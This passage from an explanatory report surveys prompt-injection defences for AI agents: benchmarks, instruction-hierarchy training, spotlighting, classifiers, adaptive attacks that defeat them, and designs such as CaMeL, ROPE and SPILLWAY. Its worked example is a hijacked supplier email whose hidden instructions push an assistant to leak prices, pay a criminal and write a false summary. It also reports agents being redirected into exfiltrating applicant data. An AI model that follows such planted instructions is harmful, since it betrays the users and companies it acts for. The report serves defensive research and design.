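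Mislabelling would be the easiest to test because the records already exist. Reviewers could go back through OWASP's 6,639 cases and note separately how each attack began, what access the attacker gained and what harm followed. For Cline, they would record a probable prompt injection, a stolen publishing token and unwanted software on programmers' machines.

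## How far can better models and filters reduce the risk?

Better models and filters stop most injected instructions in researchers' tests. They do worse against an attacker who can adjust and try again, and the strictest filters tend to make an assistant less useful.

Developers have three main ways to make a model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions. They can train it to give some sources more authority than others, mark outside text so that the model can recognise it, or add a classifier that screens the model's input or output. Because a model has no built-in separation between instructions and information, these methods can make a successful attack less likely but cannot rule it out. They also don't limit what the model can do once an attack has succeeded. Limiting that requires changes to the system around the model.

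### How researchers test a defence

In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced a set of simulated workplaces that many later studies have used. Each test gives an agent an ordinary request and plants an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the planted instruction tries to get it to send money to the attacker. The researchers paired every request with every attacker's goal in the same setting:

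| Setting | User requests | Attacker's goals | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack messages | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over an LLM judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

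AgentDojo reports three scores. The first is the share of requests the agent completes when there is no attack. The second is the share of tests in which it completes the request despite an attack and does nothing harmful. The third is the attack success rate, the share of tests in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0%, so that rate means little without the first score.

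In the original AgentDojo tests, every model completed less than 66% of the requests, and attacks succeeded against the best agents less than 25% of the time. Adding an attack detector cut the attack success rate to 8%. Those models are now out of date, but the method is still in use. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a fixed set of attacks would not be a satisfactory test, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new ones. Many developers still tested their defences only against the attacks that came with it.

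### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy" that ranks the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then any in fetched documents. One way to teach this is to pair a context containing an injected instruction with two answers, one that does what the user asked and one that does what the attacker asked. The trainers adjust the model's parameters to make the first answer more likely, and repeat this with many examples.

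Training may teach a model what typical attacks look like instead of whose instructions count. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting 48 of AgentDojo's attacks to be less conspicuous, without changing their goals or where they appeared. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, followed about 3 of the original attacks and about 10 of the rewritten ones.

Yang and colleagues' own method trains the model in rounds. A second program searches for attacks that still work on the current version, the model trains on those, and the search begins again. The training also scores each step the model takes, so that it can't do well by giving up on the user's request:

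| What the model does | Score for safety | Score for progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the injection and continues the user's task | +2.0 | +1.2 | +3.2 |
| Refuses the injection but wastes the step | +2.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Carries out the injection and wastes the step | −8.0 | −2.5 | −10.5 |

This training method reduced the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2% in tests on three benchmarks, one of the strongest published results for such a method. The trained models completed 77.9% of users' requests when there was no attack.

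A model with this training doesn't raise alarms, but it can ignore instructions it should follow. If the purchasing employee asks the assistant to follow the returns procedure in a supplier's document, the model should act on some of the supplier's instructions and ignore others. Only someone who can change the model can train it this way, so a company that buys a finished assistant has to rely on the developer's training.

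### Marking text from outside

Application developers can add markings without retraining the model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three ways to do this. The simplest puts a symbol before and after the outside text. A second way, datamarking, puts a symbol between all the words, so that a line from the supplier's terms would reach the model like this:

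`Payment^is^due^within^30^days.`

In the instructions, the developer explains the symbol and tells the model never to obey text that contains it. The third way is to rewrite the whole document in a standard code such as base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits. A capable model can still read the encoded text, but that text looks nothing like the developer's instructions.

The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, tested these methods on 1,000 documents that each told the model to reply with a particular word. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, putting symbols at the beginning and end of each document roughly halved the attack success rate. Datamarking reduced it from about 50% to about 3% when the model was summarising, and encoding reduced it to 0%.

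Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them a lot because the model made decoding mistakes, although GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Both models are now old, and the attack tested, a request to reply with one word, is much simpler than the ones against Copilot.

There is also some doubt about why marking works. Hines and colleagues intended the symbols to signal continuously where the text came from. Google's paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email and worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attack's wording. If that is the main reason marking works, the model has not become much better at identifying where text comes from, and the protection may not carry over to attacks with different wording.

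### Screening with classifiers

Classifiers like the one that missed the EchoLeak email are usually small language models. They score each piece of text, and the software removes or blocks anything above a chosen threshold.

Some classifiers are very effective against fixed attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier called PIGuard on every sentence that an agent's tools returned and deleted the ones it flagged. None of AgentDojo's standard attacks then succeeded on any model they tested.

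PIGuard also deleted text the agent needed. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent Chinese model, this cut the share of requests completed without an attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. PIGuard and a similar classifier from the company Protect AI reduced that share by a quarter to a half on every model. A supplier's contract would be hard for such a filter to handle because it contains many instructions. An organisation could lose less useful text by sending flagged text to a person instead of deleting it, but someone would then have to review the alerts.

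Even a low false alarm rate can produce a lot of alerts, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails, 10 of which contain injections, and its classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails:

attacks caught = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alert in 100 would be a real attack. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

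Other filters check what the model is about to do. One of them, MELON, runs the model an extra time for each task, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries to email the same file in both runs, the instruction probably came from the tools' output, since the second request had nothing to do with email.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

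A fixed test measures how well a defence handles attacks written before the attacker saw it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker responds to the defence, as a determined criminal would. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaking.

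The attackers had generous computing budgets and received feedback on their attempts. Besides running automated attacks, the researchers held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The automated attacks on the main prompt injection defences had these results:

| Defence | Type | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | Prompt wording | Above 95% |
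| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Fixed attacks had succeeded only about 1% of the time against spotlighting and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues describe a version of spotlighting that puts symbols around a block of text. Hines and colleagues had advised against that version because datamarking worked better, so the result is weaker evidence about datamarking and encoding.

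These rates are for attackers who could refine their attempts, so 95% does not mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would work. The contest used a different standard, under which one success by any of hundreds of participants was enough. On a selected group of tests, the participants together beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. This makes them useful to organisations now, because most of the injections researchers have found on the public web are crude. A classifier is therefore worth installing as one layer of protection, but having one is a poor reason to give an agent access it would not otherwise have.

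Ma and colleagues tested a less powerful attacker. It knew the general kinds of defence that exist but not which one it faced, and it learned only whether its attempts succeeded. It had six rounds to improve each attack. They tested ten defences on five models and ran a smaller test on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. These are some of the results for classifiers and filters:

| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
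|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| PIGuard | GPT-4o mini (2024) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | GPT-4o mini (2024) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | GPT-4o mini (2024) | 12.6% | 33.4% |

With so few rounds, the attacker did much less damage than in the 2025 study, especially on the newer models, but the perfect scores on fixed attacks were still misleading. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard reduced the agent's usefulness by more than a third, and roughly one attack in twelve still succeeded.

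A good score can also come from the model instead of the defence. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed attack in only 0.3% of tests with no defence, so any filter added to it would have looked excellent.

Attacks also tended to succeed more often when the user let outside text determine the agent's actions. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 54.2% of tests where the user did this, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, compared with 17.3% of tests where the user had specified everything, such as a new address to save. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 tests, based on four requests. In a second group of tests, two of three settings showed the same pattern.

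*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) reports a better balance between protection and usefulness. The method, developed at Microsoft, compares a model's internal numbers when it follows an injected instruction with those when it resists one. The difference gives a direction in which the numbers tend to move when the model treats text as a command. The software then shifts the numbers for every piece of tool output in the opposite direction. Because it does this to all tool output, it doesn't have to identify attacks with a classifier that an attacker could fool.

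Russinovich tested the method on five models whose internal numbers are open to inspection. The models kept 93% to 100% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. On two of them, the method cut the success rate of Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker from 67% to 17.5% and from 73% to 18.8%. The method worked less well when the attacker only changed a detail in an action the user had asked for, such as the account number in a payment.

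### Where current models stand

The most recent comparison across developers is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it gains when companies worry about attacks. Its tests take realistic office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and add attacks based on ones its own researchers have found. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
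|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The best models resist these attacks far better than the worst, and the choice of model can matter as much as any filter. The ranking near the top is less certain, because the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap and the test does not show whether either is safer. A newer version is not always an improvement, as the two Kimi models show.

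Developers also publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in the company's tests. The figures date from October, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-5.6. The lower, indirect figure is the relevant one for a company whose staff follow the rules.

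Claude Mythos Preview, released earlier in 2026, has one of the lowest published attack success rates for an Anthropic model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on its system card, describes a test by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Across 19 scenarios, single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview, compared with about 18% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero even when the attacker had 100 attempts.

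### Why the figures do not compare

The figures of 0.1% for Mythos Preview and 10% for Fable 5.2 come from different tests, with different attacks and tasks, so they don't show that Anthropic's models got worse. The same model can also do well in one setting and badly in another. According to Superalign, a blog that summarised Anthropic's own tests, attackers had no success against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding task, even with 200 attempts. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

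DeepSeek-v4-Pro is another example. With no added defence, it followed fewer than 10% of the fixed attacks in Ma and colleagues' tests, but PromptArmor reports a 51.4% attack success rate for a version labelled 0813. AgentDojo's standard attack has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train against it. PromptArmor wanted attacks that still work on the newest models, and says its success rates are higher than those of other tests. Neither figure estimates how often the attacks a company receives would succeed.

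Results also depend on the attacker's resources. Attacks got past PIGuard 71% of the time in the 2025 study and 8.2% of the time on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but the attacker in the 2025 study could see the classifier's scores. Some tests count a whole series of attempts as one result, while others count each attempt separately. Some switch off the finished product's safeguards around the model. Russinovich also points out that a model can get a low attack success rate by refusing to act, so his tests reject any defence that makes a model stop working.

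The most reliable comparisons change only one thing, such as a model with and without a filter, or two models in the same test whose margins of error do not overlap. An organisation choosing an assistant would learn more from a test that used the kinds of documents and tools the organisation works with, with the product's safeguards switched on.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

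1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 1%, each attempt fails with probability 0.99. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Other rates give these results:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

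Reducing the attack success rate from 1% to 0.1% is a real gain, because the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. But a rate that sounds negligible for one email may still matter to a company that receives thousands of malicious ones.

Real attempts are not independent, so the risk can be lower than the formula suggests. If an email fails once, an identical copy will often fail too. As an extreme case, suppose 1% of assistants always follow a certain email and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is 1%, but sending the email 100 times to the same assistant still has only a 1% chance of working.

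A milder version of this effect appeared in the tests of Claude Opus 4.6. With the safeguards off, the success rate in the computer-control test was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, and 200 would have made success almost certain, so some scenarios were evidently much harder than others. Turning the safeguards on lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

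The risk can also be higher than the formula's estimate, because an attacker can learn from failures. In the adaptive tests, later attempts worked better because the attacker had seen which earlier ones succeeded. A defender can learn too, for example by blocking a sender after the first suspicious email, but only if something detects the failed attempts.

An attacker can also buy a widely sold assistant and test emails on it without contacting the intended victim. The first malicious email a company receives may therefore have already worked many times on the same product, so the number of attempts in the company's own mailbox is a poor guide to the risk.

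## Can a system be built so that a fooled model does little harm?

A company cannot keep every malicious email away from its assistant, but it can limit what the assistant can do after reading one. OWASP's 2026 list takes this approach. Cyber Security News reports that the list's project leads want engineers to stop trying to build a model that "cannot be fooled" and to strengthen the application around it, so that a successful attack does limited damage. David C also puts most weight on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule every time. He adds that if a system's security could not tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may not be suitable for the job.

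The supplier's hijacked mailbox makes a good test case. The purchasing employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice in the supplier's latest email and to summarise the email. The assistant can read mail, search the company's files, look up supplier records, send messages and make payments. The criminal who controls the mailbox has added hidden instructions with four aims:

1. Send the competitors' prices to an outside address.
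2. Pay the invoice into the criminal's account.
3. Raise the amount.
4. Tell the employee, in the summary, that the company had already agreed to the increase.

If the model obeys all of them, all four aims succeed when that one model reads everything and can call any tool at any time.

### Three simple rules

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one of them prevents the theft. The Copilot attacks all relied on this combination. The warning is mainly for people who connect tools to an assistant themselves, because two tools that are safe separately can provide all three when combined. A single tool can also provide all three. One GitHub connector could read issues that strangers had posted, open private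 projects, and propose code changes that exposed what it had found.

If the purchasing assistant had no way to send data out, it could not leak the competitors' prices. It could still pay the criminal, because the trifecta concerns the theft of data, not money.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. It advises that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

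- It can process untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. The payment assistant needs all three. Meta also suggests letting an email agent process only mail from trusted senders, but that would not help here because the company trusts this supplier.

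An agent can sometimes switch properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses its outside connection before it gains that access. An assistant could compare a supplier's terms with internal prices in the same way, as long as it could not send data out once it had access to the prices.

The strictest rule, which David C passes on to designers, comes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, the model's privileges drop to that person's. The supplier isn't allowed to search the company's files or pay itself from the company's bank account, so the assistant can't do either after opening the supplier's email. It could still add an invoice to the accounts department's queue, because the supplier is allowed to submit one.

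| Rule | What it forbids | Effect on the payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out | Could not send the prices out, but could still pay the criminal |
| Rule of Two | Combining all three of Meta's properties without supervision | Could prepare the payment, but not make it without approval |
| Privilege drop | Doing anything that the writer of the text may not do | Could neither pay nor search the files after reading the email |

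Dropping privileges is harder when the context holds text from several people. If the employee wants to compare offers from two rival suppliers, neither supplier has the right to see the other's offer, so the rule, read literally, would forbid the comparison. Removing access to the files would also come too late if the competitors' prices were already in the context when the email arrived. The software would then have to block the channels through which the prices could leave.

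A designer can apply these rules on paper, with little effort, before anyone writes code. But they work only if the property the designer removed is really gone, and Copilot's sandbox still had an outside connection that was supposed to have been removed. The rules also don't prevent the misleading summary, because the assistant needs no special privilege to write to the employee who asked for it.

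### Fixing the plan before reading the email

An assistant that follows the simple rules may be too restricted to do its job. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs that divide the work more finely. In all six, untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once the agent has taken it in. The researchers think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to reliably guarantee this, so each design gives up some flexibility.

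In the most restrictive design, the model only chooses from a list of prepared actions and never sees their results. A customer service chatbot could fetch a link to someone's last order this way. Instructions hidden in the results cannot affect the model because it never receives them, but for the same reason it could not read an invoice.

Another design, plan-then-execute, lets the model read the results after it has committed to a list of actions. For the payment, the model would start with only the employee's request and write a plan like this:

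1. Open the supplier's latest email.
2. Find the amount and the bank account.
3. Make the payment.
4. Summarise the email for the employee.

The software then holds the assistant to that list. No step searches the files or sends an email, so the competitors' prices stay inside the company whatever the hidden text contains. An outsider cannot add actions or change their order, a property security specialists call control-flow integrity.

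The details of each action can still come from the email, so the criminal's account number, the higher amount and the false summary all get through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can rewrite that message, though it cannot add a recipient.

A legitimate plan may also contain the steps an attacker wants. If the employee had asked for a reply that used information from the company's files, the plan would have included a search and an outgoing email. The hidden text could then have influenced what the assistant searched for and what it put in the reply.

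### A model that reads but cannot act

In April 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls the tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model finds a value such as an account number, ordinary software stores it under a name such as `$account`. The privileged model can then order a payment to `$account` without receiving the number. It can also keep making decisions after the email arrives, unlike a model committed to a fixed plan.

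This design keeps the hidden instructions away from the model that can act on them, but the quarantined model still reads them and may report the criminal's account number as the supplier's. The software will then put that number into the payment. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, says he did not know of this flaw in his design until other researchers described it. In their example, an assistant takes Bob's email address from meeting notes and sends him a document, so anyone who can plant instructions in the notes can redirect the document.

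Developers can reduce this risk by restricting what the quarantined model may return. An answer that must be a number, a yes or no, or an item from a short list cannot contain an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to a search for invoices in a large set of files. A separate model examines each file and returns only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can cause its own misclassification but cannot affect the results for other files. The same design would suit the recruitment system that David C describes. A hidden line in one CV could still raise that applicant's score, but it could not lower anyone else's.

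For the payment, the quarantined model could return only the amount, as a number. Ordinary code would look up the account in the supplier's record and compare the amount with the purchase order. This would prevent the criminal from achieving the first two aims and limit the third. If the system also produced no summary, the fourth would be impossible too. A company could build this without research software, but it would be a payment tool rather than a general assistant.

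### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning") keeps more of a general assistant's abilities. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published it in 2025, partly to fix the flaw in the two-model design.

The privileged model first turns the employee's request into a program, written in a restricted form of Python. A simplified version for the payment might be:

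```
email = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", email)
pay(amount=invoice.amount, account=invoice.account)
show_user(ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", email))
```

Custom software called an interpreter then runs the program. For every value, it records where the value came from and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these records capabilities. A value inherits the records of whatever went into it. The email came from an outsider, so `invoice.account` counts as coming from an outsider too, even though a model inside the company extracted it.

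Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The policy might require every payment to go to an account from the company's own supplier records. The account number in this case came from the email, so the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the employee to approve it. The interpreter is an ordinary program that decides based on the value's origin, so the wording of the email has no effect on the decision.

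This method is called information-flow tracking, and it also protects confidential data. Any text that CaMeL derives from the competitors' price list keeps the list's restrictions, so a policy can stop the assistant from sending that text to someone who isn't allowed to read the list. This comes close to the defence against scope violations that Ravia hoped for after EchoLeak. CaMeL can do this because it passes values from step to step in ordinary code, where the interpreter can track them.

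Even a strict policy has to accept an amount from the invoice, up to any limit it sets, and let the employee read the summary.

An attacker can also influence any choices the program contains, which researchers call branch steering. For example, if the program pays overdue invoices at once and schedules the others, an attacker can hurry a payment by changing the due date. The attacker cannot add a new action, only push the program towards one it already contains.

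The designs would have these effects on the criminal's four aims:

| Design | Prices sent out | Criminal's account | Higher amount | False summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with every tool | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Plan fixed first | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Two models | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Quarantined model returns only the amount | Blocked | Blocked | Limited by the purchase order | No summary |
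| CaMeL with suitable policies | Blocked | Blocked, or needs approval | Limited, if the policy sets a cap | Succeeds |

### How much useful work is left?

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system with no defence. That is a modest drop, but other researchers have measured a much larger one.

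*SecureClaw* (2026) introduces a defence and compares it with two others on all of AgentDojo's tasks and attacks. One of the two is Progent, which uses a model to write rules about which tool calls to allow.

| System | Successful attacks (of 629) | Tasks completed with no attack (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of the tasks. Some of the gap between 30% and 77% may come from the set-up. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, and CaMeL is sensitive to how developers describe their tools. Its privileged model writes the program before any tool returns a result, so the descriptions must specify what form each result will take. AgentDojo's standard descriptions omit this information. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and Debenedetti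 and colleagues both had to add it before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in October 2026 on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. They left the policies off, so the tests measured only the effect of separating the plan from the untrusted text. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL.

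On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A company with a strong model might therefore complete noticeably fewer tasks and see no fewer successful attacks on a fixed test. The argument for accepting this loss is that CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on recognising an attack, so it should also cover attacks that nobody has written yet. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken defences with near-perfect scores by adapting their attacks to them.

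The guarantee depends on how agents pass work to each other. In one of the team's tests, where each agent ran CaMeL, a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The summary included an instruction that someone had planted in the database. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. All the attacks that still worked against CaMeL in the benchmark succeeded this way.

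Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that kept tool results out of the instruction channel. No attack succeeded after this change. It reduced performance by an additional 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

### When the plan has to change

Fixed plans suit AgentDojo better than they suit much office work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. To pay a bill in a named file, for instance, the agent only has to read the file and send the money. In an office, though, a supplier might email to say that customers must now log in to a website to download their invoices. If the model wrote its plan before reading that email, the plan would have no step for logging in.

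AgentDyn has 560 attack tests and 60 tasks with surprises of this kind. The tasks average about seven steps, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party that the agent has to follow. Li and colleagues concluded that almost all of the ten defences they tested were either too insecure or too restrictive for real use. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks with the three AgentDyn agents, because its planner could not turn the tasks into complete programs.

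Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case still, because they normally look at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model plan for the possible screens in advance. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence.

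Policies for such agents are also hard to write. A payment tool has a clear purpose, but a click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. Branch steering is easier too. Nearly every plan for browsing the web includes a step that closes cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent could then follow its plan exactly and still end up on the attacker's website.

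### Checking each action as it happens

Several systems from 2026 let the agent choose its steps as it works instead of following a fixed plan, and they check each important action just before it takes effect.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks where sensitive values, such as a payment's recipient, come from. Before the task begins, a model that receives only the user's request and other trusted information decides which sources are allowed for each value. For a payment, it might require the account number to come from the company's own records but allow the amount to come from the supplier's authenticated email. Ordinary code then enforces these rules whenever the agent tries to pay, send or change something, but the agent can read anything in any order.

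On AgentDyn with GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. Task completion fell from 46.7% to 36.7%, while the three competing systems with similarly low attack success rates completed between 6.7% and 18.3% of tasks. Across four models, ROPE's attack success rate was 0.2% to 0.3%. ROPE adds one model call per task to set the rules. Some of the researchers who developed ROPE also designed AgentDyn, so they were familiar with the problems it tests.

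ROPE assumes that an attacker cannot send email from a source that the user has named and the mail system has authenticated. The hijacked mailbox breaks that assumption. If the employee had asked the assistant to use the bank details in the supplier's email, ROPE could have accepted the criminal's account number, because the message came from the supplier's account.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) relies on the way tools organise their results. An email tool, for example, usually returns the sender's address in a separate field from the message body. SPILLWAY normally allows a payment only if the user named the account or a tool returned it in such a field, for instance as the recipient of an earlier payment, so an account number that appears only in the body of an email does not qualify. SPILLWAY also deletes text that looks like an instruction, including claims that a payee's account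 has changed.

In tests of SPILLWAY with three models in AgentDojo's four settings, the standard attack never redirected an action to the attacker's target. But one of SPILLWAY's deletion rules matches that attack's template, so the result is weaker evidence that SPILLWAY stops other attacks. An attack program trained by trial and error is a better test. It succeeded about 0.6% of the time, although it did not adjust its attacks to SPILLWAY's responses. SPILLWAY added less than half a second and, on average, less than one model call per task, while three other defences added 2.2 to 13.6 calls and up to 22.7 seconds.

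SPILLWAY has a second model that can reverse some refusals, because a strict rule also blocks legitimate work. When Lim and colleagues switched off the deletion of suspicious text, that model approved a transfer to the attacker's account after a user had asked only to pay a bill. The field check can also fail. If an invoice scanner copied the attacker's account number from the page into a separate field, SPILLWAY could treat it as reliable data. Lim and colleagues exclude such tools from their guarantee.

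Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues developed Argus (*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, 2026), which works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent that runs commands on a computer needs the kernel to open a file, start a program or make a network connection. Argus compares these operations with the user's request, stops any that do not fit, and tells the agent what it blocked so that the agent can continue. A company can add Argus to an existing agent without changing the agent's code.

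In 126 attack runs with four recent models, Argus blocked an average of 74.1% of attacks, ranging from 61.1% to 100% depending on the model. The agents' usefulness stayed between 96.8% and 98.4%. Argus is far from a guarantee, but it can stop harmful commands and file access that a check on payments would not cover. It would probably not help with the supplier's invoice. The employee asked for a payment, so a connection to the payment system fits the request, whichever account number the assistant sends.

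The published results for ROPE, SPILLWAY and Argus come from benchmarks, not from products in daily use. Researchers have also tested each other's systems, with worse results. Lim and colleagues found that some attacks got past ROPE in three of seven settings, while none got past SPILLWAY. Lim works for SAINT Machines, which publishes SPILLWAY's code. Products already commonly use simpler limits, including the content security policy and the sandbox around Copilot.

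### Who writes the policies?

Each of these systems needs someone to decide what counts as dangerous. For the payment tool alone, a company might need rules like these:

| Value | Where it may come from |
|---|---|
| Bank account | The company's supplier records only |
| Amount | The invoice, up to the total on the purchase order |
| Currency | The purchase order |
| Message to the supplier | Fixed wording, with the invoice number added |

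Someone has to write similar rules for email, calendars, file sharing and every tool the company adds later. In AgentDyn, where an agent has about 33 tools, Progent became much less useful because it was hard to set accurate permissions for so many. ROPE and SPILLWAY reduce the work for each task, but whoever sets them up still has to identify the sensitive tools and values.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL burdens its users with writing and maintaining policies. Willison, who welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that did not just add more AI, says that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". After two decades in application security, he has not fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. He hopes for a version of CaMeL with well-chosen defaults.

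A policy that is too lax can let the criminal's account through, while one that is too strict can interrupt the employee so often that they approve requests out of habit. Whatever the policy, a security team should log blocked actions. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls could reveal an attack early.

### When nothing happens except a false summary

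None of these systems can guarantee an accurate summary. Ma, Xiao and colleagues exclude attacks that only make the agent's reply misleading, and Meta warns that an agent can follow the Rule of Two and still give false information.

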